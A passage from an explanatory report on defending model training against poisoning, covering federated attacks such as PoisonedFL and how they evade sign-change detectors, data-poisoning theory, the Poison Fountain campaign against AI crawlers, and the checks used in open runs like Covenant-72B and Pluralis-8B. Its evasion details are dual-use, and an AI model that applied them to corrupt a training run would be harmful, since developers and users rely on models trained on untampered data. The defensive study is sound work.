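|---|---|---|---|---|---|
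| Krum | 53.5% | 18.1 | 19.8 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 19.7 | 11.2 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 30.0 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 19.4 | 12.9 | 38.7 | 45.0 |
| Median | 65.5% | 19.7 | 12.6 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

Keeping the aggregation rule secret made little difference to the median and helped most with Krum. The attacker's choice of direction mattered more in some cases. Against Krum on MNIST, pushing against the average gradient raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points, while pushing every parameter by the same amount against its usual direction lowered it by 24.1 points. Attackers can find the more damaging direction by testing both in a small simulated training run on their own workers' data.

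The attacks did much less harm when the server drew only ten of the 50 workers in each round. The search-based attack on the trimmed mean then lowered accuracy by 9.8 points instead of 45.0, because many rounds included few or no hostile workers.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed Divide-and-Conquer, the runner-up in the 2025 benchmark, in response to these attacks. Because it compares updates along whole directions, it can detect a group of workers pushing the same way even if no single parameter looks odd. On the CIFAR10 task, it reduced the worst loss from 36.8 points to 6.1, even though their tests included an attack designed against it. However, it still examines each round separately.

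### Keeping the same direction throughout

An attack that always opposes the honest gradient changes direction whenever the honest gradient does, so its effects in different rounds can cancel out. Xie and colleagues, who designed PoisonedFL, measured this on MNIST with the trimmed mean. For about the first 1,000 rounds, the attack by Fang and colleagues reversed around 10% of its signs from one round to the next, and the model performed badly. Later it reversed more than 40% of them, and the model recovered.

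PoisonedFL avoids this by choosing a random list of signs s at the start and keeping it for the whole run. In round t, every fake worker sends

kₜ ⊙ s

where kₜ gives the size of the push for each parameter and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The attacker estimates suitable sizes from how the shared model changed in the previous round. To check whether the pushes are getting through, the attacker counts how many parameters have moved in the direction of s over the last 50 rounds. If the number is no higher than chance would explain, the attacker makes the pushes 30% smaller.

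A neural network performs badly if its weights move far enough in almost any random direction, so the attacker's random direction doesn't need to oppose the honest one. The honest gradients cannot correct the drift if the attacker keeps adding to it.

Xie and colleagues used 1,200 genuine workers, added 240 fake ones, and drew 10% of all workers in each round. Under the trimmed mean on CIFAR10, the error rate was 34.7% without an attack, 50.0% with the attack by Fang and colleagues, and 90.0%, equivalent to random guessing, with PoisonedFL. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* raised it only to 35.2%, even though the attacker could see every honest update. This is far less damage than Baruch and colleagues found, so an attack's published results may not carry over to a run with different sampling and local training.

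A server can look for workers that always push in the same direction. Xie and colleagues tried counting how often each worker's signs changed between rounds, since honest signs change often and PoisonedFL's never do. This identified the fake workers accurately until the attacker reversed a random 8% or so of the signs in each round and made those entries tiny. The detector then failed, and the attack still ruined the model. FLDetector, which looks for workers whose updates are inconsistent over time, missed PoisonedFL because its updates are highly consistent. Keeping a history of each worker is therefore not enough unless the server uses it in a way that weakens the push or makes it visible.

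### Why a rule without memory leaves an error

In 2021, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that looking at one round at a time cannot solve the problem. Their theorem covers every training method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' names separately in each round. This includes Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and all other rules that use only the current updates. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of

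δσ²/μ

where δ is the hostile share, σ² the variance of honest updates and μ the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. More rounds of training do not remove this error. The result holds even if all workers draw from the same data, so it is separate from the error that heterogeneity causes.

The proof uses two training problems that a server can't tell apart if it ignores which worker sent each gradient. Suppose that in each round, about one worker in 100 sends −10 and the others send 0. If all the workers are honest, the −10s are genuine gradients from unusual examples, so the true gradient is −0.1 and the model should move. If one hostile worker is inventing them, the true gradient is 0 and the model should stay where it is. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its update must be wrong in at least one.

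The distance between the two correct models is the gradient difference, here 0.1, divided by μ. In general, the gradient difference is on the order of σ√δ, and squaring it and dividing by μ gives the error stated in the theorem. A flatter loss has a smaller μ and so a larger error, for the same reason that the drift in the first example goes further when little pulls the model back.

A server can tell honest −10s from false ones by recording which worker sent each value. Honest −10s usually come from a different worker each time, while false ones all come from the same worker.

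The theorem still applies to some methods that use information from earlier rounds. Momentum that the server applies after combining the updates does not help, because the combined update no longer shows which worker sent what. Centred clipping uses the previous round's result as its reference point but does not track individual workers either. In a test by Karimireddy and colleagues on CIFAR10, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* also significantly lowered accuracy with centred clipping.

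### Worker momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each worker to average its own gradients over time before the server combines anything. Worker i keeps a running average

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

and sends mᵢ instead of its latest gradient gᵢ. The server then applies a robust rule to these averages. The calculation is the same as the momentum in an ordinary optimizer, but it takes place before aggregation, so that each average belongs to one worker.

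An honest worker's random errors differ from round to round and partly cancel in the average. A constant push does not cancel. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the running average settles at

√((1 − β)/(1 + β))

times that of a single gradient. With the common coefficient β = 0.9, this is 0.23. In the example with 50 workers, the false updates are still 0.5 below the true gradient, but that is now 2.2 standard deviations instead of half of one. With β = 0.99, it would be about seven.

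Krum also now tends to select honest updates, because they are closer to one another than to the false update. The squared distance between two honest updates falls from 2d to about 0.11d, while that between a false update and an honest one falls only from 1.25d to 0.30d.

The attacker can respond by having the ten workers reduce their shift from 0.5 to about 0.11, which keeps it within half a standard deviation. Under plain averaging, the bias after 100 rounds would then be 2.3 instead of 10. A coefficient of 0.9 therefore slows the drift considerably but does not stop it.

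To remove the error completely, the coefficient has to move closer to 1 as the planned run gets longer. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with such a setting and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ))

The error tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows, whereas methods without memory have a permanent error. Adding workers reduces only the 1/n term in the error, not δ, the fraction of workers that are hostile. An operator who expects more hostile workers should use a smaller learning rate and more momentum.

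Workers can also use larger batches instead of momentum to reduce the noise that hides an attack. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) calculate in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so each worker's total computation would grow with T². Momentum reduces noise by reusing gradients that the worker has already computed.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested worker momentum by training a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR10 with 25 workers. Five workers were hostile in most tests, but 11 were hostile in the inner-product manipulation tests to make that attack stronger. Each worker used a small batch of 32 images, which adds noise that makes these attacks harder to detect. Momentum generally improved all five aggregation rules tested, and more momentum made training steadier. Centred clipping was the best rule in almost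 every test. Against the two attacks that rely on noise to go undetected, it came very close to the accuracy of a run without attackers.

These experiments support using worker momentum with centred clipping when the same workers take part throughout and hold similar data. They do not show how it would perform against PoisonedFL, and Xie and colleagues did not test worker momentum among their eight defences. The method is less useful when workers hold different data. If the workers are hospitals, for example, averaging over time removes the random part of each hospital's updates but not the lasting differences between their patients, and an attacker can still hide a constant bias within those differences.

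### Attackers who change identity

Worker momentum relies on the same workers being hostile in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the attacker can control a different set of workers in each round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance so that an attacker cannot return under new names. Registration does not help if malware moves between genuine devices or a machine fails intermittently.

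Averaging over many rounds can even do harm in these cases. If a hostile worker becomes honest, its running average still contains its earlier false gradients, and the higher momentum coefficients that the theory recommends keep them there far longer than β = 0.9 would. Dorfman and colleagues estimate that worker momentum averages gradients over roughly the last √T rounds, or about 100 in a run of 10,000.

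Their own method, DynaBRO, reduces this to the order of log T, or about ten rounds. It gets the accuracy of a large batch without computing one every time. In each round, the server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. The workers compute gradients on batches of 1, 2ᴶ⁻¹ and 2ᴶ examples. The server applies a robust rule to each of the three sets and combines the results:

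g = g₀ + 2ᴶ(g_J − g_{J−1})

where g₀ is the result for single examples and g_J the result for batches of 2ᴶ. Large batches are rare, but when one occurs, the factor 2ᴶ makes up for its rarity. On average, the differences add up to the result that the largest permitted batch, of about T examples, would have given. A hostile minority can hide only a very small bias in a batch that large. The average amount of computation per round grows only with the logarithm of T. Since a worker could turn hostile partway through a large batch, DynaBRO also includes a filter to limit the damage from such changes.

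Dorfman and colleagues proved that DynaBRO learns almost as fast as the best methods for fixed attackers if the set of hostile workers changes in no more than about √T of the T training rounds. With more changes, the guarantee weakens in proportion to their number. The proof assumes that all workers draw from the same data, that fewer than half are hostile in any round, and that the noise in honest gradients has a fixed upper limit. Few real runs will meet all three conditions exactly. No method can yet defend against an attacker who can switch workers every round, so controlling who may join is as important as choosing the aggregation rule.

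### Workers who are absent or late

Worker momentum also requires each worker to take part often enough to build up an average, and most workers in large federated systems do not. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained a model on FEMNIST, the server drew 60 of 3,400 workers per round, so each took part in about one round in 57. With β = 0.9, a running average mainly reflects a worker's last ten or so gradients. In this setup, those gradients would span more than 500 rounds and come from very different versions of the model.

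For smaller groups, the server can keep each worker's last momentum and include it in rounds when that worker is absent. Hostile workers then remain a minority of the inputs even if they make up most of the workers drawn in a round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) develops this idea. The stored values take up memory, however, and were computed on an older version of the model.

Semi-asynchronous training also makes small biases harder to detect. The server updates the model once enough fast workers have reported and accepts slower workers' results later, so honest updates come from different versions of the model and disagree more. If delays increase the spread of honest updates by 50%, an attacker can make its own updates deviate 50% more without becoming easier to detect. *PoiSAFL*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is an attack designed for this kind of training. An operator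 who relies on worker momentum should therefore limit how old an update may be, even if that means discarding some honest work.

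## Screening training data for poisoning that lowers accuracy

When one organisation trains a model on its own machines, an outsider normally has to attack through the training data. The organisation can inspect every example before using it, which the server in federated learning cannot do. But nobody can read trillions of tokens, so most of the inspection has to be automatic. Attackers can also test their poison against the filters that developers have published.

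### Why effective poison is hard to design

The attacker has to predict what a model will learn from data that is mostly clean. This is the two-level problem again, now with a budget. The attacker has to

choose P to maximise L(V; θ\*(P)), where θ\*(P) minimises L(D ∪ P; θ) and |P| = ε|D|

Here D is the clean training data, P the poisoned data, V a separate set of clean examples, and ε the ratio of poisoned to clean training examples.

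To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how a small change in P affects the damage:

dL(V)/dP = dL(V)/dθ\* · dθ\*/dP

The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second describes how the finished model would change if the poison did, and measuring it directly would mean training the model again for every small change. When training has reached a minimum, calculus gives a shortcut:

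dθ\*/dP = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L(D ∪ P; θ\*)/∂θ∂P

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a network with 10 million parameters it has 100 trillion entries. The shortcut works well for convex losses. A deep network has many low points, and a run with a different random start may end at a different one, where the poison may not work.

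Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used H without storing it and trained a second network to generate thousands of poisoned images at once. Poisoning CIFAR10 for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, still took 162 hours on eight graphics cards. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the training procedure.

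### From spam filters to neural networks

Early work, such as a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, concerned spam filters. It described filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter move at the same time. Lu, Kamath and Yu treat poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first, because the developer trains on data the attacker has already poisoned.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a convex classifier whose boundary depends on the few training examples nearest to it. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one poisoned image raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The training set had only 100 images, so that image was 1% of the data. When Lu, Kamath and Yu kept the poison at 3% and enlarged the training set, the attack did less damage.

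Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much harm any attacker could do to a particular defence. Their defender discards every example outside an allowed region, such as those too far from the centre of their class, and then trains a convex classifier. Since losses are never negative, the model's loss on the clean data cannot exceed its total loss on clean and poisoned data together. The worst case is therefore at most

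the maximum, over all P inside the allowed region, of the minimum over θ of L(D ∪ P; θ)

with L here the total loss divided by the number of clean examples. The attacker and the defender now compete over the same quantity, which makes the limit much easier to compute than the original problem. It holds only approximately for performance on new data, and only if outliers among the clean examples have little effect on the model. With 3% poison, two image datasets proved resilient, but the error of a classifier of film reviews could rise from 12% to 23%.

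A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison to get past common outlier filters. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had neighbours that looked normal, and constrained the optimization so that the examples would pass the filters. With 3% poison, the error rose from 12% to 29% on film reviews and from 3% to 24% for a spam filter trained on Enron's emails. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the weakness of such filters to their assumption that poison lies far from clean data.

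Attacks on neural networks were much weaker at first. The attack that Steinhardt and colleagues derived from their limit raised a small network's accuracy on MNIST by 0.4 points. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) did more damage in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They first ruined a model by changing its weights directly, then searched for poisoned examples that would make training settle at those weights. The table gives the points of accuracy lost with three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

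| Model and dataset | Accuracy without attack | Flipped labels | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 23.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 0.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 95.0% | 0.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 |

Some of the accuracy loss that Lu, Kamath and Yu reported in 2023 came from poisoned images with pixel values that no genuine image contains. When they restricted the MNIST poison to the normal range, logistic regression lost 11 points of accuracy instead of 23, and the convolutional network lost 5.9 instead of 9.6. Checking for impossible values takes almost no computation, so developers should do it in any case.

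### The minimum share of poison

The 2023 work also explains why small amounts of poison often fail. Training can settle at a ruined model w only if the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel there:

g(D; w) + ε · g(P; w) = 0

where each g is an average gradient. In logistic regression, the clean data may pull the weights of a bad model back towards zero, and the poison has to push them outwards with equal force. Measured along w, no single example can push outwards by more than about 0.28, whatever the attacker puts in it. If the clean data pull back by 0.028, the attacker therefore needs at least one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

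Linear regression with a squared error has no such limit, because a more extreme example always shifts the fitted model more. If the developer accepts examples of any size, an attack can succeed with any share of poisoned examples.

For neural networks, Lu, Kamath and Yu proved that an attacker must cross a similar threshold to produce a particular model, though crossing it may not be enough. They estimated that reproducing a ResNet-18 that had lost 21.7 points of accuracy would take 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, but the minimum they could prove was about a quarter of that. These thresholds apply only to a particular ruined model, and smaller amounts of poison can still produce a less damaged one, as the loss of 13.7 points at 3% poison shows.

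### Owners who poison their own data

Some people alter their own images before publishing them so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Researchers call the results unlearnable examples. The owner adds a small change σᵢ to every image xᵢ, keeps the label yᵢ, and has to

choose σ₁, …, σₙ to maximise L(V; θ\*), where θ\* minimises the training loss on all the pairs (xᵢ + σᵢ, yᵢ)

with a limit on the size of each change so that people do not notice it. Lu, Kamath and Yu point out that this is nearly the same two-level problem as poisoning. The difference is that the training set contains no clean data to pull the model back, so changes too small to see can be enough.

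The protection therefore depends on altering nearly everything the model will learn from. A company that also has unaltered photographs of similar subjects can learn from those instead, and the altered images are then mostly wasted examples. Owners also cannot update images that someone has already downloaded. Lu, Kamath and Yu mention critics who say the method gives "a false sense of security". *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the tools people use against AI training, cites evidence that even enlarging an image weakens related protections for artists.

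### How much text it would take to degrade a language model

Lowering a language model's general ability seems to require poisoning a share of the whole corpus, whereas planting a backdoor can take as few as 250 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents if each were about 1,700 tokens long, as in the 250-document study.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage directly. They trained language models with a fraction ε of the tokens corrupted, using larger fractions than the backdoor studies, and compared each with a clean model of the same design and training length. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

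Δ = C · εᵃ

Simple theory predicts an exponent a of 2. A clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the loss is almost flat, so moving the model a distance proportional to ε raises the loss in proportion to ε². A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed during training. In the smaller models, the exponent started near 1 and fell, so small amounts of poison did more harm than the simple theory predicts. In the larger models, it rose towards a value above 1. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples cause the difference, but applying their solvable model to real language models requires assumptions they have not proved.

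In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) also added noise to training data for translation and language modelling. They found that the loss changed predictably with data quality and that models tolerated moderate corruption. Both results suggest that an attacker needs a lot of bad text, but a document designed to mislead might do more harm per token than random corruption.

Attackers need far less poisoned data if they concentrate on one subject. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite work on Nightshade, a tool that alters images, which found that fewer than 100 altered images corrupted an image generator's output for a chosen prompt. A language model could be similarly vulnerable on a little-used programming library with only a few hundred pages of documentation. Poisoning that subject would hardly change the model's average loss, so a developer would have to test such subjects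 separately.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed poisoned material to AI companies' crawlers. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous participant told The Register, a technology news site, that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies.

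The Register's article *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* traces the idea to the 250-document study, which it describes as showing that a few documents can degrade a model's quality. But the poison in that study worked only with a trigger, and the campaign's faulty code and text have none, so the study provides little evidence about whether the campaign can work.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the campaign's documents in August 2026 and checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found errors in 68% of the sample, including invented facts, misused programming functions and broken logic. One fluently written document reported a baseball game involving a team that does not exist. They found no errors in the other 32%.

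Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text, stored only 14 of the campaign's documents between January and June 2026. AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect, so they could have collected many more, but it would take millions to make up 0.1% of a large corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, and its effect is unmeasured.

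Nepenthes, an older tool, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, and found one page generated by Nepenthes.

### Checking sources and removing copies

An operator can start by recording the source and date of each document. Since degrading a whole model takes a lot of text, limiting how much any one website can contribute would force an attacker to spread the poison over many sites. Blocking known sources also helps, but a list of them is likely to be incomplete. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found several sources of generated text in Common Crawl. Reddit posts disclosed three of them but not two others, which were both run by the developer of Iocaine, a crawler trap.

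A website with a good record may still serve poisoned data later. Some large image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of containing the images themselves. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have bought enough expired addresses to replace 0.01% of two such datasets for about $60. If the compilers store a digital fingerprint of each file when they make the list, later users can detect such a replacement.

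Strangers can also add text to a trustworthy page. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers could use public discussion sections to place poison across the web. They also introduced HalfLife, a method for estimating how much of the poison would remain after crawling and filtering. An operator could use such an estimate to decide whether to keep comments when extracting text from a page.

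Deduplication removes repeated or nearly identical documents, so it works against attackers who publish the same text many times. For example, Common Crawl stored 179 pages from one homemade crawler trap, but they contained only 55 different texts. Deduplication does almost nothing against a program that writes new text for every request, and all 14 stored Poison Fountain documents were different.

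### What quality filters let through

Developers normally pass web text through a series of rules and classifiers that remove spam, menus and garbled pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran several kinds of text through the filters used to build three public datasets. The table shows how much of the text passed.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
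| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

The filters that removed most of the Poison Fountain text did so because of its format. A rule that most words must contain a letter accounted for most of the removals, and it removed genuine documentation even more often. The unfiltered pages scored low partly because only 28% of them were in English.

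Poisoned code was even harder to separate from ordinary code. The filters for StarCoder2, a model trained on public code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Nearly all the poisoned code was syntactically valid, and the filters do not test whether a program does what it should. StarCoder2's data come from code repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poison to a repository.

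Filtering out text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, catches gibberish but can favour well-written poison. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. Small changes in format can also matter more than content. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built their own crawler trap, 91.9% of its pages passed FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% passed when paragraphs didn't end with full stops.

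They also asked six language models to find the errors, and the models agreed only weakly to moderately with the human checkers. Code can be tested more directly, by running it and checking that the functions it calls exist. Checking facts in ordinary prose is harder, and checking a whole corpus would take a lot of computation. An operator could check only sources that are new, unusually large or important to one subject.

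### Removing examples by their effect on training

A developer can also screen documents by their effect on the model rather than by how they look. The simplest method removes the examples with the highest loss. This catches wrong labels and random text, but it also removes rare and difficult examples. Attackers can also design poison with a low loss, and the attacks by Koh and colleagues passed a filter of this kind.

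Influence methods estimate whether the model would be better without an example. For an example z among n, the score is

s(z) = (1/n) · ∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇L(V) is the gradient on trusted validation data and ∇ℓ(z) the gradient on z. The score estimates how much the validation loss would rise if the developer removed z and retrained, so harmful examples have negative scores. The defender needs the same matrix H as the attacker and has the same trouble with deep networks. In a corpus of billions of documents, the effect of any one is also too small to estimate reliably, so it makes more sense to score whole websites or collections.

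A defence called Sever finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Lu, Kamath and Yu tested it against their 2023 attack with 3% poison. With Sever, a convolutional network lost 5.6 points of accuracy on MNIST instead of 9.6. Sever helped less when the poison stayed within the normal range of pixel values, where the network lost 4.4 points instead of 5.9. The developer also has to choose how many examples Sever removes, which means guessing the amount of poison.

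Deep Partition Aggregation trains models on separate parts of the data and has them vote. This guarantees that m poisoned examples cannot change the result if the winning answer leads by more than 2m votes, because they can change at most m votes. But each model learns from only a small part of the data. With 1,200 parts, the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.1% to 95.5% without any attack. Poison amounting to 0.8% of the data lowered the accuracy of the network without the defence only to 96.4%, so in this case the defence reduced accuracy more than the attack did. The defence was worthwhile for logistic regression, where it lowered accuracy by one point but reduced the damage from the attack from 8.3 points to 4.7.

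### Small trial runs

A developer can also train two small models, one with a doubtful source and one without, and compare their losses on trusted text. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about one fifty-thousandth of the computation needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The developer can therefore test many sources and repeat each comparison to see how much the results vary by chance.

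Trials on small models may not predict the damage to large ones, though. Halder and colleagues found that both C and a in their formula increased with model size. A larger C means more damage at every level of poison, while a larger a means that damage falls faster as the poison becomes rarer. For example, if a small model has C = 2 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 5 and a = 1.3, then 10% poison would raise perplexity by 20% in the small model and 25% in the large one, but 0.1% poison would raise it by 0.2% and 0.06% respectively. A developer should therefore run trials at several model sizes and with several amounts of the doubtful source.

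### The cost of discarding good data

Even an accurate filter removes far more clean text than poison when poison is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poison but also removes 5% of the clean text. It removes 13.5 billion poisoned tokens and about 750 billion clean ones, or about 55 clean tokens for each poisoned one.

Filters seldom remove clean text at random. FineWeb's filters kept only three in a thousand pages of the genuine technical documentation that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested. A developer who relied on them to keep out Poison Fountain would lose most of the material that could teach the model to use the same software correctly. Models seem to tolerate moderate amounts of random corruption, so removing a large, useful source to get rid of a little poison can lower accuracy more than leaving the poison in. A developer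 can compare the two options in a trial run, provided they also test the model on the subjects that the source covers.

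## Checking contributions to runs open to strangers

The organisers of a run open to strangers have to check each machine's work without repeating all of it. Reports from March and July 2026 describe two large runs with different safeguards. The organisers of Covenant-72B tested the updates that participants sent. The company Pluralis, which trained Pluralis-8B on its Agora system, controlled who could join and kept the most sensitive jobs for its own machines.

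### How Covenant-72B scored its participants

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) had introduced in a smaller run. Participants earn cryptocurrency tokens for useful updates. A machine called the validator sets how much each participant earns and selects whose updates enter the model.

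The validator begins by measuring whether an update helps. It takes a small batch of text D and computes the loss before and after applying the update Δₚ from participant p:

score(p, D) = L(θ; D) − L(θ − βΔₚ; D)

A positive score means the update lowered the loss. The step size β is smaller than the run's learning rate, because one participant's update is noisier than an average of many, and larger steps often gave negative scores.

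A good score does not prove that the participant did any work. Everyone can download everyone else's updates, so a participant could copy one, or register twice and send the same update under both names. The validator therefore assigns each participant some text and computes the score twice, once on the assigned text and once on random text. An update normally helps most on the text it was computed from. The validator records +1 if the score is higher on the assigned text and −1 if it is lower, and keeps a running average. This average rises above zero for an honest participant and stays near zero for a copier.

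Scores from different rounds are hard to compare, since the same participant using the same method can get very different scores in consecutive rounds. The validator also has time to test only a few participants per round, five in the smaller run. It ranks them against one another and feeds the result into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which builds a lasting rating from many small contests. The final score is this rating multiplied by the running average, so a copier earns almost nothing however good the copied update is.

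Checks that need less compute cover more participants. The validator confirms that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the participant's parameters with its own to see whether their models have diverged. In the smaller run, each failure cut the participant's running average by 25%, so five in a row reduced it to less than a quarter of its original value.

In each round of Covenant-72B, the validator selected up to 20 of the highest-scoring participants. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the validator selected 16.9 of them. The system then rescaled the updates relative to their median length, which, unlike norm bounding, needs no threshold chosen in advance. With 17 updates in the average, each participant controls about 6% of it.

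### What Gauntlet can miss

Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a participant may still send one very bad update before the validator can lower the participant's score, or do harm that the scoring never detects.

The first risk exists because most updates are accepted on the basis of the sender's reputation. The smaller run averaged 15 updates per round but tested only five participants, so on average at least ten updates per round had not passed that round's loss test. A participant could work honestly for weeks and then send a harmful update. Giving all updates the same length limits the damage any one of them can do. Lidin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants in practice and did not slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated.

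Undetected harm is a more difficult problem. For a small step, the score is approximately

score(p, D) ≈ β⟨∇L, Δₚ⟩

so only the part of the update that points along the gradient counts. In a model with billions of parameters, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. An attacker could add a random push as long as the honest update itself and, after rescaling, still get about 71% of an honest score. Covenant-72B accepted about 69% of submissions, so a slightly worse update could often get in. If the attacker repeated the same push every round, it would build up in the same way as the small biases that get past robust aggregation rules. This is a calculation rather than a tested attack, but it shows why a loss test should not replace a robust rule.

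The payments also discourage people from splitting their hardware among many identities. The validator squares the scores before dividing the reward, so one participant with a score of 10 earns ten times as much as ten participants with a score of 1 each combined. This does not deter a saboteur who has no interest in the money.

Participants also have to trust the validator. In the 2025 version, the validator with the largest token deposit supplied both the checkpoints and the list of selected participants. An attacker who took over that machine would not need to get past the scoring.

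### How Agora controlled who could join

Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the seven-stage pipeline that trained Pluralis-8B. The first stage takes in the text, and the last computes the loss. Outside contributors could join only the five stages in between, each of which also had four Pluralis machines. No outside contributors took part in the first 5,000 of the run's 60,000 steps.

After that, a central service called the Authorizer controlled who could join. Avraham and colleagues write that the service checks that a machine is powerful enough, that other machines can reach it, that its owner has an account and that it runs an unmodified copy of the Agora software. It then assigns the machine to whichever stage needs more capacity, so an attacker cannot choose which layers to hold. Each admitted machine receives a signed credential, which the other machines can verify without contacting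 the Authorizer. Credentials expire quickly, and the operator can expel a machine by not renewing its credential.

The run had room for about 60 contributors at a time. It received 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses and refused 99.98% of the requests. 89% of the refusals happened because the run was full. Outdated or modified software, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens together accounted for less than 0.5%.

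In each averaging round, the workers in a stage averaged 5% of their weights. Only Pluralis machines computed these averages, so a contributor could not send a false average to everyone else, but it could still submit false weights. The machines took a plain average, weighted by the number of examples each worker had processed, and a single hostile worker can control the result of such an average. The safety of this step therefore depended heavily on the software check. Such checks are hard to enforce on other people's hardware, because an owner who can alter the software may also be able to alter what the machine reports about it.

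Pluralis also monitored the run with two services. One compared the machines present with the admission records and accepted training-loss reports only from machines entitled to send them. The other collected figures such as processor use and gradient size, and alerted the operator if the loss diverged or gradients exploded. But contributors' machines supplied many of these figures, and Avraham and colleagues note that the operator had no privileged channel to confirm that a machine was doing its work. Workers that failed two of their last three averaging rounds were supposed to shut themselves down, which would remove faulty machines but not an attacker who had disabled the rule.

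### What a run without a known attack can show

Neither report describes an identified attempt to sabotage the model. Lidin and colleagues write that Gauntlet filtered out submissions that seemed low-quality or in bad faith, such as suspected copies. But people who copy updates usually want to be paid without working, and they gain nothing from ruining the model. Agora's refusal of modified software is also weak evidence of an attack, since people also modify software for innocent reasons.

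The two runs show that a useful model can be trained with these safeguards in place. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre. Agora continued through 669 arrivals and 607 departures of contributors. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss recovered within a few thousand steps.

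Avraham and colleagues tested a model of about one billion parameters by making workers time out or disconnect during averaging. Training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each round. A saboteur could miss one round in three without breaking the shutdown rule, but about 45% of the workers would have to do this to push participation below 85%. The tests did not cover false contributions.

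A smooth loss curve is also weak evidence that nobody interfered, because a subtle attack may leave one too. Pluralis trained a comparison model on its own cluster with the same data. Over the first 27,000 steps, which were all the comparison covered, its loss was slightly lower than the open run's. Unreliable averaging among honest workers could explain the gap. Late in the Covenant-72B run, the loss began to level off until the organisers lowered a learning rate from 1 to 0.65. Neither case shows signs of sabotage, but a small, persistent attack could have had similar effects. To find out how well their checks work, organisers would have to add hostile workers of their own to a test run and count how many the checks catch.

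### Checking the messages between pipeline stages

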